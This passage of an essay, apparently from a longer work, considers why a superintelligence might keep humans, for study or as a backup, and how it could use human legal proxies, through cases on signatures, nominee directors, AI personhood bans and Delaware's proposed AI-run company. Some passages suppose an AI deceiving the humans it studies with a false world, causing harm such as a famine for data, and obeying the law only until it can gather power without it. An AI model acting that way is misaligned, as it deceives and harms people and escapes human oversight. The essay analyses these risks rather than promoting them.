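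People can also be informative without observing or judging anything. Some have argued that a superintelligence would keep humans around to study them. They reason that a system that expands into space might one day meet aliens, which could be the greatest threat it ever faces. It can't study aliens in advance, so it would study the one intelligent species it knows that has built thinking machines. By this argument, even an AI that only wanted as many gold atoms as possible would have a reason to preserve humans. The person who proposed the idea thought humans would keep yielding clues for billions of years, but wasn't overwhelmingly confident in the argument and didn't think it applied to every superintelligence.

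This seems a good reason to keep information about humans, but a much weaker reason to keep humans themselves. One critic thought a single generation would provide more than enough data. Lost history can't be replaced, but an AI could keep very detailed records. Storing scans of much of humanity would take only a small part of the solar system's resources. The AI might also learn more from simulations than from living people, because it could run the simulations thousands of times under different conditions.

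Humans may not be the best guide to aliens either. If intelligent species usually build machines that replace them, any aliens a superintelligence met would probably be machines, and it could learn more about them by studying other AI systems. It could also study animals or design new forms of life. The original proposer replied that leaving out humans would omit some of the most interesting parts of the AI's origins. That is probably true, but each further century of study would reveal less than the one before, and the AI would keep humans alive for study only if that remained a better use of resources than anything else it could think of.

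The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge gave an interviewer two other reasons why machines might keep people. One was that machines rely on living things in so many tangled ways that ending that reliance completely would be very hard. The other was that if all the machines disappeared, people would build their way up to advanced AI again, so humanity is a kind of backup.

Scans could not replace living people as a backup, because turning a scan back into a person would require a working machine, while living people can reproduce without equipment. But a superintelligence would probably rather store copies of itself in several distant places. A copy could take over within days, while human survivors might need centuries to build a new AI, which might also have different goals. An AI that wanted gold atoms would gain nothing from a successor that wanted something else, so humanity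 would be a useful backup only for a system that wanted advanced machines of some kind to exist. People might also build a rival AI while the original was still running.

Neither role requires any understanding. A fruit fly can be very useful to a geneticist without understanding genetics. Human subjects might even be more useful if they didn't know about the study, because people often behave differently when they know that someone is watching. A superintelligence would then have a reason to hide the study from them, and perhaps to build a false world around them.

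A scientific interest in humans wouldn't give a superintelligence a reason to treat them well either. One participant in the discussion about aliens pointed out that accurate reconstructions of history would probably contain lives as poor and short as those of the past. An AI studying how societies respond to famine might have to cause one. Some people think a simulated human is as much a person as a living one, and if they are right, the simulations could add a great deal of suffering. Simulated people would also have almost nothing to bargain with, because they couldn't stop supplying data the way the tailors near Delhi could by taking off their cameras.

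## Signing, owning and answering for things in law

The law can make people useful to a superintelligence because of what they are, as a fruit fly is useful to a geneticist. A superintelligence that wants a warehouse could find one, negotiate the price and draft the deed, but it couldn't own the building, because the law doesn't treat an AI system as a legal person. A legal person, such as a human or a company, can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. To get the warehouse lawfully, the superintelligence would need a legal proxy, someone who signs, owns, holds office or bears liability on behalf of another party.

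The legal demand for humans has little to do with ability. A land registry would refuse to register a superintelligence as an owner, however good a landlord it would be. Susskind thought people might keep some jobs for moral reasons, and this demand is similar, but a statute applies even where nobody involved cares whether a human does the job.

Someone also has to answer for mistakes. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and made the airline pay about C$800.

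### AI systems and legal personhood

Four US states have banned legal personhood for AI, and legislators in 12 states have proposed such bans since 2022, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Other recent measures reserve particular jobs or duties for humans.

| State | Date | What the measure does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Denies legal personhood to AI, animals, objects and features of the environment | Law |
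| North Dakota | 2023 | Denies legal personhood to AI | Law |
| Utah | 2024 | Denies legal personhood to AI | Law |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Excludes AI from the legal meaning of "human being", "life" and "natural person" | Law |
| Oklahoma | 2026 | Denies legal personhood to AI | Passed the House in March |
| Ohio | 2025–2026 session | Declares AI nonsentient and denies it legal personhood | Bill |
| California | January 2026 | Stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously | Law |
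| Delaware | April 2026 | Bars nonhuman entities from holding a licence as a nurse or physician | Law |

Tennessee's House passed its bill by 93 to 2 (AI Law Wiki, 2026), and Oklahoma's passed its own by 94 to 2 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026). The bans change little for now, because AI systems already lacked such rights. Their main effect, according to AI Frontiers, is to stop judges from recognising AI systems as persons later.

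Cody Maynard, who proposed Oklahoma's bill, said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). He also wanted to stop companies from blaming AI for car crashes. California's law deals with that worry more directly and applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

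Courts have refused to recognize AI systems as inventors or authors. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to patent two inventions he credited to an AI system called DABUS. A US appeals court ruled in 2022 that an inventor must be a human being, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. Britain's Supreme Court ruled against him later that year. Thaler also tried to register the copyright in a picture, listing another of his systems as the author. He lost on appeal in March 2025, and on March 2, 2026, the US Supreme Court declined without comment to hear that case, according to Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. Schneider (2026), in *The Final Word?*, calls this the end of the road, at least for now. The refusal leaves the appeal ruling in place, but it doesn't mean the justices agreed with it.

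These rulings mostly don't create work for people willing to lend their names to an AI's inventions. A US patent has to name whoever conceived the invention, so a person who merely put their name to a superintelligence's idea would be making a false statement. If no human conceived any of it, nobody can lawfully patent it. Owning property has no such requirement, so a person can own a warehouse without having come up with the idea for it.

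### What a signature requires

Making a contract can take very little understanding. In 1933 Harriet L'Estrange, a café owner in Llandudno, Wales, ordered a cigarette machine from a company called Graucob and signed the order form without reading the small print. The machine soon jammed and she sued, but the small print excluded any warranty that wasn't on the form. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), the court held her to it. Lord Justice Scrutton said that without fraud or misrepresentation a signature binds the signer, and that it is "wholly immaterial whether he has read the document or not." Parliament has since let courts strike out some unfair terms, but the rule about signatures still stands in English law.

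The main exception for people who misunderstood what they signed is narrow. Rose Gallie, a 78-year-old widow, wanted to give her house to her nephew so that he could borrow money against it. His business associate, Lee, brought her a deed and told her it gave the house to her nephew. She had broken her glasses, so she signed it without reading it. The deed actually sold the house to Lee, who never paid her and mortgaged it to a building society. Gallie died during the case, and her executor lost it in the House of Lords in *Saunders v Anglia Building Society* (1970).

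The judges kept an old defence for people who, through no fault of their own, can't understand a document without help, such as those who are blind or can't read. They must still show that the document was radically different from what they thought it was, and that they took reasonable care. Gallie had meant to transfer her house, and the document did transfer it, but to a different man from the one she intended.

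A court would probably not allow this defence just because a superintelligence had written a contract too complicated for anyone to follow. Someone who signs a contract knowing that she can't follow it has taken a risk. If she had no particular expectation of what it said, she can hardly claim that it was radically different from what she expected. She would have a better case if the superintelligence had misdescribed the document, for example by telling her that a deed transferring her house was a routine permit.

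The signature rule mainly protects whoever relies on the document. The building society had lent money relying on Gallie's deed and couldn't have known about her glasses. A legal proxy who understood only the instruction to sign could therefore be useful to an employer, but would run a serious risk.

A person who signs a contract for an AI system takes on more risk than an ordinary agent. An agent's signature normally binds the client, but an AI system can't be a client in this sense, so if there is no company in between, the person who signs may owe the money. Someone hired through RentAHuman to sign a contract to buy a warehouse may therefore be liable for the price, while someone hired only to deliver the contract would not be.

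### Offices that require judgement

Company directors owe their company care and judgement, and ignorance rarely excuses a failure to provide them. Lillian Pritchard was a director of her family's reinsurance brokerage in New Jersey. She knew almost nothing about the business and didn't read its accounts while her sons took out millions of dollars that belonged to clients. In *Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (1981), New Jersey's Supreme Court held her estate liable for more than $10 million, saying that a director should have at least a rudimentary understanding of the business. Pritchard needed to know that brokers may not spend their clients' money, but not how to price reinsurance.

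Professionals who certify something usually have to understand even more. In 1981 two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. A change to the supporting rods had doubled the load on one set of joints, and nobody at the engineering firm had done the calculation that would have revealed the problem. Missouri revoked the licences of the project engineer and of his boss, whose seal was on the structural drawings, although the boss had left the details to others. An engineer's seal is a statement that a competent person takes responsibility for the design. If a superintelligence designed a bridge on principles that engineers couldn't follow, none of them could honestly seal the drawings. The law might have to accept another kind of evidence, such as loading the bridge with lorries full of gravel.

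In practice, people have held offices like these while knowing next to nothing. In 2012 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the Guardian and the BBC investigated nominee directors, who sell the use of their names on official company documents while somebody else owns and runs the company. The journalists found 28 such directors fronting more than 21,500 companies, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Secrecy for Sale* (2012). The real owners ranged from Russian oligarchs to discreet but law-abiding property speculators.

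That is an average of nearly 770 companies each. A director who worked 2,000 hours a year could have given each company a little over two and a half hours. Few clients wanted even that much. ICIJ reports that one firm in Panama promised its nominees would be "completely ignorant to the happenings of your corporation." It also notes that the service is not in itself illegal.

Tax Journal (2012) reported that Britain's business secretary, Vince Cable, had promised to review the trade. Since 2016 Britain has required most companies to name the people who really control them, and in November 2025 it began requiring directors to verify their identity. These rules make it harder to hide behind a nominee, but a director can still comply with them without knowing what the company does.

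Nominees can stay in business despite Pritchard's case because courts usually examine what a director knew only after something has gone wrong, and most companies never face that examination. A superintelligence could therefore find an ignorant director useful for years, though the director would be relying on nothing going wrong.

### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can be blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. She calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

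One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots had little practice flying by hand at cruising altitude, partly because the autopilot normally did it, and they stalled the plane. They made serious mistakes, but public discussion tended to overlook how automation had contributed to them.

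The same pattern appeared after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation. Prosecutors said she had been streaming a television show on her phone, so she was partly at fault, but she had far less control over the car than the company that designed the test.

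Elish describes how people end up taking the blame for an automated system's failures, which tends to happen without anyone planning it. A legal proxy might be hired only to take the blame. The pay would have to cover the risk of a lawsuit or a prison sentence, and somebody who didn't understand the business couldn't judge how much that should be.

Laws that put a human in charge of a machine's decisions can create the same problem. In 2026 California's legislature passed a bill that would stop employers from relying solely on software to dismiss or discipline workers. If an employer relied mainly on software, a human would have to "corroborate" its output, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. As of mid-September, the governor had not signed or vetoed the bill. Such a rule could give a manager real power to stop an unfair dismissal,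 but a manager with ten minutes and no access to the evidence would mostly be there to take the blame.

### Contracts and companies without people

Some lawyers think the law may not need a human at all. This is already partly true for contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, two computer programs can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. The contract binds the people or companies that use the programs. There still has to be a legal person on each side, but nobody has to sign anything.

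Courts may still need to ask what somebody knew. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, let the trading company B2C2 sell digital coins at about 250 times the market price. Software made the trades on both sides. Quoine reversed them, B2C2 sued, and the case depended partly on whether B2C2 had known that the other side was making a mistake. In 2020 most of the judges looked at what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the software, and Quoine lost. This approach suits a program that follows fixed steps, but it would work less well for a superintelligence whose decisions no programmer had foreseen.

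The law professor Shawn Bayern argues in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that a limited liability company can exist under US law without any members, and that its governing agreement can give legal force to the decisions of software. The software would then have most of the practical benefits of being a legal person. State laws normally close a company that has no members, but Bayern reads those rules as defaults that founders can change.

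Bayern's main critic on this point is Matthew Scherer. By Bayern's account, Scherer objects that the statutes define such a company as an organisation of one or more persons, and that courts would not tolerate a result so far from what legislators intended. Bayern replies that definitions don't override a statute's working rules, and that several states expressly allow companies without members. Virginia, for example, lets a company form before it has any members. This shows that a company without members is not absurd in itself, but Virginia's rule seems meant for companies still waiting for an owner. A judge could therefore accept a company that is waiting for its first member and still refuse to let software run a memberless one forever.

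In *Algorithmic Entities*, Lynn LoPucki (2018) worries more about what such companies would do than about whether they are possible. He expects them to prosper first in crime and terrorism, where they would have the greatest advantage over human-controlled companies.

Delaware, where more than two million companies have their legal home, may soon settle part of the question by statute. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) describe a company that could own property, make contracts and sue in its own name while an AI agent managed it. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, which is leading work on the plan with the state. These companies would operate only in a supervised 30-month trial. The bill awaits the legislature's return in January 2027, according to the law firm Fasken's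 *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026).

The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) still leaves a role for a human. Each AI company would need exactly one member, either a person or an ordinary Delaware company, and would dissolve if it had none. The member would put up the money and sign official filings under penalty of perjury. If the AI agent stopped managing the company, the member would have to run it until a new agent took over.

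The member is normally not liable for the company's debts as long as the company has enough capital. But the member becomes liable if they let it do business that they knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose. So the member can ignore the agent's daily instructions but must understand the purpose well enough to notice when the agent strays from it. If the company's real purpose were beyond human understanding, the stated purpose would have to be something simpler, such as running a warehouse.

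Critics worry that too little would restrain these companies. According to Fasken, they argue that people in business behave well partly because they could lose their jobs, reputations or freedom, and that an AI agent faces none of these risks. James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, fears that the plan could protect AI companies and their investors from responsibility, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency*. Requiring these companies to hold more capital would help victims get paid, but might not be enough. In a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca points out that many AI companies could run on the same underlying model, so one defect could make them all cause harm at once.

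### How long the demand would last

Even if the law stayed as it is, it might not create jobs for many people. If each person served as a director of nearly 770 companies, as the nominee directors did, about 2,600 people could cover every company in Delaware. Stricter rules would create more jobs. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) want natural persons to control AI systems, and they oppose companies run only by machines. If the law required each of those people to understand the business, one person could look after a few companies at most.

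People disagree about whether the law should give AI systems rights or personhood. On October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that doing so risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. Salib and Goldstein, however, want advanced AI systems to be able to own property and make contracts. AI Frontiers argues that a system with assets to lose might have a reason to obey the law. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, thinks current trends point towards some form of eventual recognition.

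The Pope's warning is a good reason to be careful about AI personhood, but requiring a human name on the paperwork would not be enough to address it. A director who knows nothing about a company can obscure responsibility about as well as software can. Human responsibility is meaningful only if the person could have noticed the problem and stopped it.

A superintelligence that obeyed the law might also want to change it. Because it can't sue, it would have no remedy in court if the human who legally owned its warehouse sold the building and kept the money. The human would be the likely cheat, like a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay. If the law let the superintelligence own the warehouse, it would avoid this problem and wouldn't need a proxy.

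All of this assumes that the superintelligence has a reason to obey the law. It would have a reason while it needed banks to move its money, suppliers to honour its orders and police to keep trespassers out of its warehouse, since they all care who the legal owner is. If it could defend and supply the building without their help, the deed would be of little use. AI Frontiers similarly says that a sufficiently powerful AI might gather wealth and political power without any legal status.

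Demand for legal proxies could therefore end much faster than demand for plumbers. A legislature could make human owners unnecessary with a single vote, whereas building enough robots to replace the world's manual workers would take years.
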